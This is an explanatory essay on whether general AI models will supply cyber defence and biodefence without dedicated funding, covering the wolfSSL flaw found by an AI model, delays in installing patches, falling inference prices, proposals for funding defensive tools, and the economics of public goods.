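# Will general AI models supply cyber and biological defence without dedicated funding?

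## What arriving as a byproduct would mean

Companies train general AI models, such as the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, for many tasks rather than a single field. People use them to write letters, summarise documents and build software. Two other uses affect public safety more directly, namely finding flaws in software and interpreting the genetic material of viruses and bacteria. Cyber defence means closing weaknesses in computer systems before attackers use them. Biodefence means detecting and stopping dangerous outbreaks, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release.

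Some people expect ordinary progress in general models to supply most of this defence as a side effect, in which case a government or charity would gain little by setting money aside for it. Others think someone must still deliberately fund dedicated tools, data, repair labour, sensors, and the work of getting all of these into use. A dedicated tool is a model, program or service that its makers built or tuned for one defensive job. Dedicated funding here means money that someone spends so that a defence exists or people use it, beyond what ordinary sales of general models would pay for.

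A claim such as "the models will do it for free" can mean several things, some of which may be true while others are false. Telling them apart requires understanding how a defence gets from a discovery to the people it protects.

### The vocabulary of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something its owner never allowed, such as giving up a password. An exploit is a working method for using that flaw, often a small program. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, for instance because outsiders can't reach the faulty code. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the software's makers have a fix, so called because defenders have had zero days to prepare.

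Researchers have long found flaws by reading code and by fuzzing, which involves feeding a program huge numbers of random or deliberately broken inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing requires little understanding of the program, but it is worse at finding flaws that make the program accept something it should refuse, because these flaws don't cause crashes.

Much of the world's software is open-source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code. Each project has maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what goes into it. A researcher who finds a flaw normally practises coordinated disclosure: the researcher tells the maintainers privately and holds back the details while they work on a fix. Anthropic, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the usual terms as publication 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. (Anthropic is the company that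 makes Claude, and Project Glasswing is its programme for scanning important software with its strongest model.)

A CVE record is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of software flaws run by the American non-profit MITRE. Each entry has a number, so everyone who ships the software can tell that they are talking about the same flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without public notice, so the catalogue misses some repairs.

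### Two chains

Defending software takes six steps: finding a flaw, checking it, reporting it, fixing it, releasing the fix and installing it. A model's first output is a candidate finding, a suspected flaw that nobody has yet checked. Triage means establishing whether the flaw is real, new and serious. At Anthropic, an outside security firm or the company's own staff reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then write a fix and release it. Users still have to install this upstream patch, meaning a fix from the project itself.

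A patch protects users only once they install it. Someone whose router runs the old code gains nothing from an accurate report, and may be worse off for a time, since a public patch shows attackers where to look. Published statistics tend not to cover installation. Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as "patched upstream" on its dashboard of open-source findings once a patch has landed after the report. The figure is useful, but it measures what maintainers have done, and a flaw can be counted before any user has updated.

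Biodefence also depends on a chain of steps: sample, sequence, analyse, decide and respond. Someone collects a sample, such as a nasal swab or wastewater from a treatment plant. A laboratory then reads the genetic material in it. Sometimes the laboratory reads all of the material without choosing a target in advance, which is called metagenomic sequencing. Analysts use software to work out which organisms are present and whether any of them is new or spreading. An official then judges whether the evidence justifies a response, which may be tests, isolation, better ventilation, drugs or vaccines. Biosurveillance is the routine version of the early steps, together with the collection of reports from doctors and hospitals. A correct alarm protects nobody if no official acts on it, just as a software patch protects nobody if it isn't installed.

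Cyber and biological defence differ in ways that affect the cost of "free" defence. A model can scan open-source code that is already on the internet, but a lab has to process physical samples from an outbreak before there is any data to analyse. Copying a software fix costs almost nothing, while each vaccine dose costs money to make and deliver. Biological surveillance also has to continue even when it finds nothing, so its costs recur.

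### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library, a body of code that other programs build in, and its job is to encrypt connections. Manufacturers use it in smart-home sensors, routers and industrial tools, and Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* puts its reach at about 5 billion devices and apps. When such a device contacts a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a digital identity paper that a trusted authority has signed, and the library checks the signature.

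In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found that the wolfSSL cryptography library could accept a forged certificate. An attacker could have used one to make a fake bank or email website look genuine to users. According to Anthropic, the model also built a working exploit. The flaw, now CVE-2026-5194, affected only copies of the library that combined certain signature methods.

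The early steps went quickly. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, its public file on the flaw, dates the discovery, the report and the maintainers' acknowledgement to 26 March. Anthropic's own security team checked the finding without an outside firm. wolfSSL rated the flaw critical and put the time to fix at one day. On 8 April, thirteen days after the report, it released the fix in version 5.9.1 and advised all users to update. The CVE record, MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), followed a day later, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and credit to Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher. It probably helped that wolfSSL is a company as well as a library, with staff whose job is to maintain the code.

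Installing the repair then depended on other people. Many Linux computers get their software through a distribution, an organisation such as Debian or Ubuntu that packages thousands of programs and sends out updates. Debian offers a fast-moving edition called unstable and numbered stable releases, which keep older versions of each program for years. Debian 13 carries wolfSSL 5.7.2 and Debian 12 carries 5.5.4, so instead of simply adopting version 5.9.1, a packager has to rework the repair to fit the older code, which is called backporting. The dates below come from Debian's *wolfssl*, a log of every upload of the package; Debian's page on the flaw, *CVE-2026-5194*; and Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026).

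| Date in 2026 | Days after release | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 14 | Debian unstable receives version 5.9.1 |
| 21 May | 43 | Debian lists releases 11, 12 and 13 as vulnerable |
| 30 May | 52 | Ubuntu lists all seven releases, 16.04 to 26.04, as "Needs evaluation" |
| 13 July | 96 | Debian 12 receives a backported fix |
| 17 July | 100 | Debian accepts a backported fix for a later update of Debian 13 |
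| 7 August | 121 | Debian still lists release 13 as vulnerable |

Part of the delay came from Debian's judgement of the flaw, which its *CVE-2026-5194* still labelled a "Minor issue" for release 13 on 7 August, although the library's makers called it critical. Both ratings could be reasonable, since a flaw that is serious for a router may matter less on a system where few programs use the library, but Debian gives no reason beyond the label. Batching may also have added to the delay. Debian's *Accepted wolfssl 5.7.2-0.1+deb13u2 (source) into proposed-updates* (2026), the notice for the Debian 13 package, shows that the packager backported fifteen security fixes together.

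Anthropic published its technical account on 2 June, 55 days after the release and a little later than convention required. Debian 12 users waited another 41 days for their package. There is no sign that these delays harmed anyone. The German technology site heise, in *Security vulnerability*, saw no indications of attacks in April, and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" on 21 April. But both checks came before the details were public, so they don't show whether attacks occurred over the summer. Routers and sensors are harder to track than Linux distributions, because each manufacturer must build the new version into its own firmware and the owner must then install it.

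### Three things "free" can mean

Arriving as a byproduct could mean, first, that a skill appears in a general model although its developers did not train for it. This is plausible for finding software flaws, since a model that has learned to write and debug code should also notice other people's mistakes. Outsiders have trouble confirming it, because only the developer knows what went into the training. If a company trained its model on thousands of security exercises, somebody paid for the skill. The wolfSSL discovery could have come from either general training or deliberate security training.

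A separate claim is that a general model does the job without a dedicated tool around it. Anthropic and its partners used a harness, the software that gives a model code, tools, tests and a procedure for checking its own findings. Theirs maps a body of code, starts copies of the model to scan it, triages what they find and writes the reports. The strict version of the claim is therefore false for this programme. A looser version might hold if a harness is cheap to build and one design serves thousands of projects. Anthropic now gives its harness to qualifying customers on request, and Cisco, one of the partners, has published a specification so that others can build a system like its own.

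The delivery claim, that the defence reaches its users without anyone paying for that purpose, matters most for budgets. It does not follow from the training and tool claims. In May 2026 Mythos Preview had the skill, but only Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations could use it, because Anthropic judged that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Public models are restricted too, though Anthropic runs a verification scheme that lets security professionals work without some of the restrictions. The gap between skill and delivery is wider in biodefence. If a future general model could interpret any genome perfectly without special training or software, the training and tool claims would both hold, but laboratories would have no more wastewater samples to analyse than before.

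### Whose money

Ordinary commercial spending is what firms spend in the normal course of business, as when a bank buys a model subscription and scans its own code, or wolfSSL repairs the product it sells. Anthropic sells business customers a tool for this, Claude Security, and they patched over 2,100 flaws with it in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually wait on volunteers. Defence that arrives this way is fully a byproduct, since nobody had to set money aside to protect the public.

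Subsidy by AI companies is harder to classify. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that it does not own, triaged the results and reported them to the maintainers at no charge. It also supports maintainers through a programme called Claude for Open Source. By the definition above this is dedicated funding, because model sales alone would not require it. AI companies may keep doing it for their own reasons, as a believer in the byproduct view could argue. Anthropic points out that the projects it scans underpin much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package that it adopts. Scanning a package you run yourself is close to ordinary prudence, even when others benefit. However, a company can stop whenever its priorities change, and it chooses which projects to help.

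Public or charitable money comes from governments, foundations and donors, who need no commercial return. CISA's entry on the wolfSSL flaw is a small example, since a public servant assessed the flaw and anyone may use the assessment. The category is much larger in biodefence, because a city that monitors its wastewater protects people who will never be its customers. The categories can also mix, as when a foundation pays maintainers with donations from technology companies. This raises the question of whether the companies would have spent the money anyway.

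### The counterfactual question

A grant that paid for a useful defence was not necessarily useful itself, since the defence might have come anyway. The value of dedicated funding depends on how much earlier or more widely the defence arrives than it would have without that funding.

Both parts can go into one measure. Each day's gain is the share of users protected with the funding minus the share who would have been protected without it. The measure adds up these gains, giving more weight to days when attackers are active. In an invented example, 1,000 machines run a flawed program. One grant brings the fix to all of them 30 days sooner, a gain of 30,000 machine-days of protection. Another brings it to only 200 machines, whose owners would otherwise never have updated. The second grant gains 200 machine-days every day, so it overtakes the first after 150 days if the machines stay in use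 that long. People who expect general models to improve fast will think most grants resemble the first and bring protection forward by a few months, while people who worry about neglected systems will look for grants like the second.

For the wolfSSL flaw, the answer differs between finding the flaw and installing the fix. Had Anthropic never scanned the library, another researcher might have found the flaw before long. Version 5.9.1 fixed 22 numbered flaws, with reports from a Korean university, a security firm working with Claude and several independent researchers, and wolfSSL remarked on how many good AI-assisted reports it had received. But the flaw had been in every version since 3.12.0 without anyone reporting it, and nobody can know whether the next finder would have been a researcher or a criminal. We therefore don't know how much time the scan gained. The gain from faster installation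 is easier to estimate. Debian 12 got its fix 96 days after the release and Debian unstable after 14, so if two weeks is about as fast as packagers can go, paying for a packager's time could have given Debian 12's users the fix about 80 days sooner. That assumes a lack of money caused the delay, but the "Minor issue" label suggests the packagers may have had other flaws they thought more urgent.

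## The case that general models will supply defence anyway

People who expect defence to arrive as a byproduct think dedicated funding gains a few months at most. A commenter, stavros, made a short version of this argument in March 2026 in *Vulnerability research is cooked*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. If language models can find a great many flaws in a program, stavros asked, why wouldn't its owner run them and patch everything they find until no model can find any more?

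The fuller argument borrows from people who were mostly writing about something else: a computer scientist on the history of AI research, a security researcher on the future of his trade, and AI companies on their own products. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Skill at defence comes with general skill at code and reasoning, so nobody has to train a model for it specially.
2. General methods overtake specialised ones, so a dedicated tool soon falls behind the next general model.
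3. Firms already pay to secure their own code, and the price of any given level of ability keeps falling.
4. A model that can find a flaw can also write the repair.

Therefore a donor who pays for defensive AI mostly buys something that the market would have supplied soon afterwards.

### Security skill as a side effect of coding skill

Anthropic's red team tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. In an April 2026 technical post, it reported that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to have its security abilities, which followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. The education company DeepLearning.AI made a stronger claim in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reporting that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. A company can leave hacking out of its training goals while its data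 still contains thousands of bug reports, repairs and security exercises from the public internet.

Skill at fixing code and skill at finding vulnerabilities would plausibly improve together. A programmer fixing a crash follows a value through the code until it reaches a place that can't handle it. Someone looking for a vulnerability does the same with a value that an attacker controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, also reports large improvements on many kinds of test beyond security.

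Outside evidence also supports this. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested the cyber skills of successive models since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner's exercises. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when AISI's testers directed it to and gave it network access. But the same trend would appear if companies had quietly added more security training to each generation, so it doesn't show where the skill came from.

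Deliberate specialisation still adds something. OpenAI's announcement *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the tuned GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% at reproducing known flaws, against 81.8% for plain GPT-5.5, and 39.5% at turning known flaws into working exploits, against about 26%. Some of that gain may come from fewer refusals, since OpenAI made the tuned model more permissive as well as more capable. On these results, the general model already has most of the skill needed to reproduce a flaw, but less of the skill needed to exploit one.

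This premise supports the training claim, that the skill appears without anyone training for it, and the evidence for it is good in the case of software flaws. It has no bearing on who builds the software around the model or who runs it.

### The bitter lesson

A dedicated tool could still beat a general model that picked up its skill by accident. The usual reply is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

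Sutton's explanation is the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computing power, in which case building in human expertise is almost the only way to do better. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, which general methods can use and hand-built expertise mostly can't. His example is chess. In 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and many of the researchers who had spent years giving programs a human understanding of the game took it badly.

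Suppose a foundation funds a three-year project to build a tool that finds software flaws using rules written by experts. The finished tool would have to compete with general models three years newer than the ones its designers had in mind.

In March 2026 Thomas Ptacek, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, applied the lesson to security. Ptacek had spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living. He expected that within months people would do much of the important work in his field by pointing a general coding model at a program's source code and asking for zero-days. He had several reasons:

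- A model has already absorbed huge amounts of source code, including how the parts of large systems such as Linux connect.
- It has also absorbed the published catalogue of bug classes, the recurring types of mistake that most exploits use.
- Finding a vulnerability is largely a matter of matching code against those classes and then working out whether an attacker's input can reach the mistake.
- An exploit either works or it doesn't, so a model can test its own guesses, and it can go on guessing all night.

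In Ptacek's account, expert attention used to be scarce and went to valuable targets such as web browsers. Researchers would learn the internals of font-drawing code because that knowledge helped them break into browsers. A lot of duller software got little scrutiny from skilled attackers or defenders, and models remove that scarcity of attention.

Ptacek's main evidence is a method that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described to him. Carlini downloads a project and runs a short script that goes through its source files one at a time, each time asking Claude to find an exploitable flaw starting from that file and write a report. Claude then checks in a second pass whether each reported flaw is really exploitable. Changing the starting file sends each attempt down a slightly different path, so the attempts together cover a lot of code. Ptacek had imagined that a security model would need analysis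 tools, including fuzzers, but Carlini used none of them, and Ptacek reckoned that anyone could write the scripts in 15 minutes.

Ptacek reports a success rate of almost 100% without saying what he counted. When outside firms and Anthropic later checked 1,752 of the more serious findings from Mythos Preview, about nine in ten were real. Either rate would make a very simple harness useful. But Anthropic and its partners later built a bigger one, which suggests that the short script left room for improvement. One of Ptacek's friends, at a large software vendor, thought he had underrated tools, and expected people who combine models with program analysis and formal methods (mathematical checks on what a program can do) to get the best results. Ptacek said he would be happy to be a little wrong about tools.

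This supports the looser version of the tool claim, in which some software around the model is necessary but costs little. It doesn't show that general products beat dedicated projects, because Sutton was comparing methods. The machine that beat Kasparov came from a dedicated project, in which IBM paid for special hardware that only played chess. It won because its builders spent their money on search. A defence fund could follow the same advice by buying computing time for general models instead of building in expert rules.

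Ptacek also states the lesson more harshly than Sutton did. He writes that decades of specialised work turned out not to matter. Sutton's claim is about which methods win in the end, and he describes researchers turning to human knowledge for improvement in the shorter term. That shorter-term improvement may be what matters to a hospital that criminals are attacking this year.

### Firms that already pay

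AI companies have a commercial reason to keep improving their models' coding ability. As Ptacek points out, they have invested tens of billions of dollars in models whose clearest selling point is writing software, and finding flaws draws on the same ability. Customers who pay for coding help therefore also help to fund better security research, whether or not they care about security.

There is also direct demand for defence. Cloudflare, an internet company and Project Glasswing partner, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, and rated 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. A company like Cloudflare has a strong reason to keep paying for this, because a break-in would drive customers away.

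General models can also reach defenders through security vendors. OpenAI's partner programme lets vendors build GPT-5.5 into the products and services they sell, and its announcement displays the logos of 28 security, technology and consulting firms, including CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks. A regional hospital may never prompt a model itself and may have no staff who could judge the answer, but it probably buys security products, and those may improve without a grant or any decision by the hospital. This is the argument's best support for the delivery claim.

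OpenAI says that its scanning service, Codex Security, covered more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026, and that over 500,000 findings have since been fixed. Software made that judgement automatically. Human reviewers marked about 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI doesn't say how serious they were. The service was a research preview, so the figures show that firms used it but not how much they would pay for it. Anthropic also subsidised Glasswing, with $100 million in credits for members. Those members include Apple, Google and Microsoft, which could certainly have paid, so I wouldn't read the subsidy as a sign of weak demand.

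Access has widened since the spring. Anthropic has replaced the original arrangement with three tiers, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. A prediction that the May 2026 restrictions would fade quickly would have been at least partly right.

### How fast the price falls

Firms that can't afford a scan now may be able to afford one soon, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured this by finding the cheapest model at each date that matched or beat a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard test). On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, GPT-4's score cost $37.50 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in March 2023. By July 2024, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, reached the same score for $0.10. Across six benchmarks, prices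 fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, with a median of 50. The median rises to 200 on data since January 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Their tokens can be cheap while their answers are expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from MIT, dealt with this by pricing the whole job: the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark, multiplied by the price of each. They then fitted this equation:

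$\ln P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{S}{1-S} + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon$

Here P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the model's score as a fraction, t is the date in years and ε is the error. The second term holds performance fixed, so the price for the same quality of work falls by a factor of e raised to −β₂ each year. Among models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and price, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The factor was 31 for models with the highest scores on a set of hard science questions and 1.7 for those with the lowest.

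These rates lead to very different futures for a defender. Take an invented scan that costs $10,000 today:

| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | Cost of the same scan in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | Epoch AI, median | $4 |
| 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues, upper end | $100 |
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, lower end | $400 |
| 1.7 times | Gundlach and colleagues, lowest-scoring models | about $3,500 |

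At any of the first three rates, the cost of the model would no longer justify a grant within two years. At the last rate, it would still deter a volunteer. However, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 price points for the benchmark closest to security work, which tests whether models can repair real bugs in real programs. That is too few to rule out that the price has not fallen at all.

Most buyers also don't pay the price of a fixed ability, because they move to larger models that reason for longer. As a result, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose over the same period. Defenders may have to move to newer models too, since attackers will have them. They also have to keep paying for scans, because code changes. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried about such costs, which a company can't spread over many users as it can training costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the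 inference cost burden* (2026) replies that the burden may be temporary, because the same ability soon costs much less. That argument works well for flaws that last year's models could find.

### From finding the flaw to writing the repair

Stavros's plan requires fixing flaws as well as finding them. The newsletter article *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview* approvingly quotes Anthropic's red team, which wrote that the abilities that make models dangerous also make them "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws in important software". There is good reason to expect finding and fixing to go together. To prove that a flaw is real, a model has to locate the faulty code and build an input that triggers it. That input can then be used to test a repair, since the repaired program should no longer fail on it.

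OpenAI has turned this into a product, Codex Security, which looks for a plausible flaw, works out whether an attacker could reach it, gathers evidence, drafts a patch and checks the result. A person then decides whether to apply the patch. OpenAI says its models have also produced patches for critical flaws in major browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel.

Ptacek's point about clear success and failure applies much better to exploits than to patches, though, because a patch is harder to check. One working input proves that a flaw exists, but a patch has to stop every such input and leave everything else working, including other people's programs that depend on the old behaviour.

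A ready-made patch saves less time when most of the delay comes after the fix is released. Debian 12's users did most of their waiting for the wolfSSL fix after the library's developers had released it, and a perfect patch attached to the bug report would not have shortened that part of the wait. A supporter of the byproduct view could fairly answer that backporting is also coding, so a model could have adapted the patch to Debian's older version. That would extend the premise to one more step, and a packager would still have to decide that the flaw deserved attention.

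### What the strongest claim still needs

The argument that defence will arrive without dedicated funding holds only if somebody has a commercial reason to act at every step, for every system that matters. Companies have that reason for their own products, but it is much weaker for a library that thousands of firms use and none of them owns, because each firm can wait for another to pay. OpenAI has a great deal to gain if models can do the whole job, yet it writes that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone", and it is paying human security researchers to help open-source projects finish repairs.

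*Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), a developer's comment on Ptacek's essay, describes a Linux kernel security mailing list that received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now receives five to ten a day. Most are correct, and different people have begun to report the same bug. These duplicates are good evidence for the byproduct view, since they suggest that another searcher would soon have found the flaw if the first hadn't. But the project also had to bring in more maintainers to deal with the reports.

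Ptacek is pessimistic about getting fixes installed. He isn't very worried about Chrome, iOS and Android, which have money, expert staff and automatic updates. He worries about the routers, printers and databases in every regional bank and hospital chain, where somebody has to drive to the building and press a button. Criminals used to leave many of these machines alone because skilled attackers had better targets. If models make that skill widely available, the same progress that helps defenders will remove this accidental protection. The argument therefore also depends on repairs reaching these machines before attackers do.

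The argument needs even more support to cover biodefence. Ptacek's explanation depends on tests that are quick and easy to repeat, and a model can run a program thousands of times in a night. But finding out whether a new virus spreads easily between people requires samples, laboratory work or cases. The commercial premise is also weaker, because most of the people an early warning protects are not customers of the company providing it.

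## The case that dedicated tools, data and money are still needed

People who favour dedicated funding mostly accept that general models will become very good at finding flaws, but they doubt that the rest of a defence will arrive in time. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make this case in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. "Existential security" means safety from disasters that could end or permanently cripple civilisation, but the paper's list of AI tools worth speeding up also includes better information security and early detection of dangerous pathogens.

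They accept much of the byproduct view. They expect companies to build most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and they find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades. For the most obviously profitable applications, extra effort might gain only weeks or a few months. But some applications earn little, are hard to envision, or face an obstacle that better models won't remove. They think a deliberate effort could bring some of these forward by many months or even years. AI is growing so fast that there aren't enough people and money to pursue every good opportunity, so some wait.

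These estimates are judgements, and the essay measures no past speed-up. *Preparing for Launch*, published in August 2025 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, comes closer to a measurement. It credits Operation Warp Speed, the American government's Covid vaccine programme, with an mRNA vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. The programme combined market incentives, coordination across government and simpler regulation. However, the comparison is with earlier vaccines, so it doesn't separate the programme's effect from what the companies would have managed without it in the same emergency.

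### Why a few months could matter

When models improve quickly, a tool that keeps up with the newest ones can do much more than one that lags by six months. A small speed-up can also mean that a defence arrives before the threat instead of after it. If attackers gain an ability in spring and defenders can counter it only in summer, developing the defence one season sooner removes the whole period of exposure.

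IFP similarly argues that a lot may depend on which AI abilities arrive first, since AI could help someone design a deadly virus and could also improve the systems that watch for new pathogens. It writes that no "iron law" of computer science or economics makes defence grow in step with offence. Abilities tend to arrive early in fields with plenty of training data and few physical obstacles, so a funder who supplies missing data might change the order. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) likewise holds that the balance between offence and defence in AI-powered cyber tools isn't predetermined and will vary from tool to tool.

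The argument fits software imperfectly. A model that can find a flaw for a maintainer can find the same flaw for a criminal, so no grant can make the defensive skill arrive before the offensive one. A funder can only affect who uses the model first and how many users have installed fixes by the time attackers have an equally good one. Defenders may not have long. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), most assessments hold that China either already has models with such cyber skills or will have them in slightly less than a year.

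IFP thinks speeding up defence may be enough in cybersecurity, because defenders can deploy the same automation quickly. It is more worried about parts of biosecurity, because vaccines and air disinfection are slow to deploy compared with how fast the worst pandemics spread. There it also wants to restrict the means of attack, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen the sequences and check their customers.

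### Four levers

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to bring an application forward.

Dedicated funding can first supply data and evaluation. A model learns a task from examples and from a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and many fields have neither. One of Forethought's examples is AI that helps people avoid big mistakes in their decisions, which might need a dataset of mistakes that others have already identified. Scoring can matter as much as examples. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, could improve by playing against itself because the rules settle who has won. In a January 2026 call for project proposals, IFP asks for cyber defence benchmarks and training exercises in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. A computer can check such a proof automatically, so AI companies could use the exercises directly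 in training. If they did, their next general model would gain the skill, and to outsiders it would look like a byproduct of general progress.

The authors accept Sutton's point to the extent that the next generation of models may make obsolete any work on harnesses and post-training, which is further training that adapts a model after its main training run. They think this work can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes at a critical time or compounds, such as by producing good training data sooner. For example, if the harness that Anthropic and its partners built gets a widely used library repaired six months early, it was worth building even if next year's model doesn't need it.

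The third lever is the allocation of computing power (compute). As AI does more of the research in a field, progress will depend increasingly on how much compute the field gets. Many models also give better answers when they use more compute on a question. Using this lever mostly means persuading the AI companies and governments that control compute. A company's choice about who gets access to a scarce model works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the 50 or so that already had Mythos Preview, a choice that affected whose code the model examined first.

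The last lever is removing barriers outside AI. Forethought suggests better user interfaces, a trusted brand, and institutions ready to adopt a tool when it arrives. Some users may also need a complementary technology first, such as good privacy protection. The barriers in cyber defence are often ordinary. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow best practice. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* also says that defenders often fail to use the good practices they already have, let alone new AI tools. IFP argues that AI may soon be able to rewrite the old code in critical infrastructure, but that slow government procurement would delay the result, and that officials could start on that problem now.

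The four levers address different versions of the claim that general AI progress will supply defence as a byproduct. Better data would only speed up a skill that general models may acquire anyway. Removing barriers outside AI would help with delivering defences, where the byproduct claim is weakest, and I think this lever has the most persuasive case of the four for defence.

### Where extra money achieves little

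The two authors also give reasons to doubt their own proposal. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, describe several ways in which an investment can come to nothing:

- Companies may already have taken the best opportunities.
- A grant may displace private work. If a foundation pays for a tool, a company that would have built it may do something else, and the field soon returns to the path it was on.
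- Automation may make the work very cheap to repeat later.
- The technology may change so much that the work no longer matters, as happened to older translation software when deep learning arrived.

The paper doesn't treat these reasons against dedicated funding as decisive. Companies might take a year or two to adjust, and a temporary gain can still matter if it comes at a crucial time. Funders can also choose work with a weak commercial incentive, or work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs human input or experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. The paper recommends aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and favours good datasets over harnesses that fit only one model.

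Under this advice, a tool that scans a bank's own website is a poor use of a grant, because banks already pay for such tools and the next general model will probably do the job better. Collecting genetic data from wastewater is a much better use. Few customers pay for it, samples missed this winter can't be collected later, and the data will remain useful whichever model analyses them. Backporting fixes for Debian falls somewhere in between, since its users don't pay for the work directly but a model may soon do most of it cheaply.

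Sometimes the right decision is to wait for better models. IFP wrote in 2025 that formally verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better models might suddenly make it affordable. In such cases, IFP would rather spend money on detecting when that happens, and on the policies and relationships that allow quick deployment afterwards. Someone who holds the byproduct view could agree with nearly all of this.

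### Buterin's argument for favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar argument about technology in general in 2023. He argued that the direction of technical progress matters as well as its speed, and that seeking profit won't automatically lead people in the right directions. His examples were environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments made agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became much better because decades of concern about climate change led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. In his account, one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one solves, but only if people set out to solve it.

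In both cases deliberate effort came before success, but that doesn't establish how long the solution would have taken without it. Neither case involved a general technology that improved every few months and could do part of the work.

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up technologies that protect people more than those that help attackers. He also cares about who controls the defence, because he thinks free societies do best when defence is easy and doesn't depend on a powerful protector. By that standard, a defence that people could use only with one AI company's permission would fall short even if it worked. This gives him a reason to fund open alternatives even if doing so wouldn't speed up defence.

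Buterin's later essay *d/acc* (2025) answers the criticism he found most compelling, which came from people who work on AI safety. They said the programme would be fine with half a century to prepare, but superintelligence might be only about six years away, so people also had to slow down the dangerous work. To do that, Buterin considered legal liability and, if liability proved too weak, an ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He called both temporary stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He values a delay mainly for the defences people build during it.

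Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up good applications to slowing bad ones. One group can speed up a useful tool without anyone else's agreement, but if one developer abandons a dangerous project, another may take it over.

Buterin has also made a point that favours the byproduct view. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario of very fast AI progress that, in its pessimistic version, ends in disaster. He objected that it gives new powers to one side while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin thought that a world able to achieve this would have far better defences too. This is a good reason not to compare future attackers with today's defenders. However, a society that can build a defence may still not do so, for instance because nobody has a reason to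 pay for it.

### Who pays for protection that everyone shares

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A repaired open-source library is an example. In IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), Miles Brundage notes that open-source code runs in hospitals, power grids and banks, and he proposes a deliberate effort to defend it with advanced AI. Early warning of an outbreak is also a public good, because a city's wastewater tests protect people elsewhere who didn't pay for them.

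A little algebra shows why sales revenue underfunds such things. Let c be the cost of a repair and v_i the amount that user i gains from it. The repair is worth making if

$\sum_i v_i > c$

but a user who acts alone will pay only if that user's own v_i is greater than c. Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and 10,000 firms would each gain $100 from it (these are invented figures). The total gain is $1 million, twenty times the cost, yet no firm would spend $50,000 to gain $100. The firms could club together, but each would do better to let the others pay.

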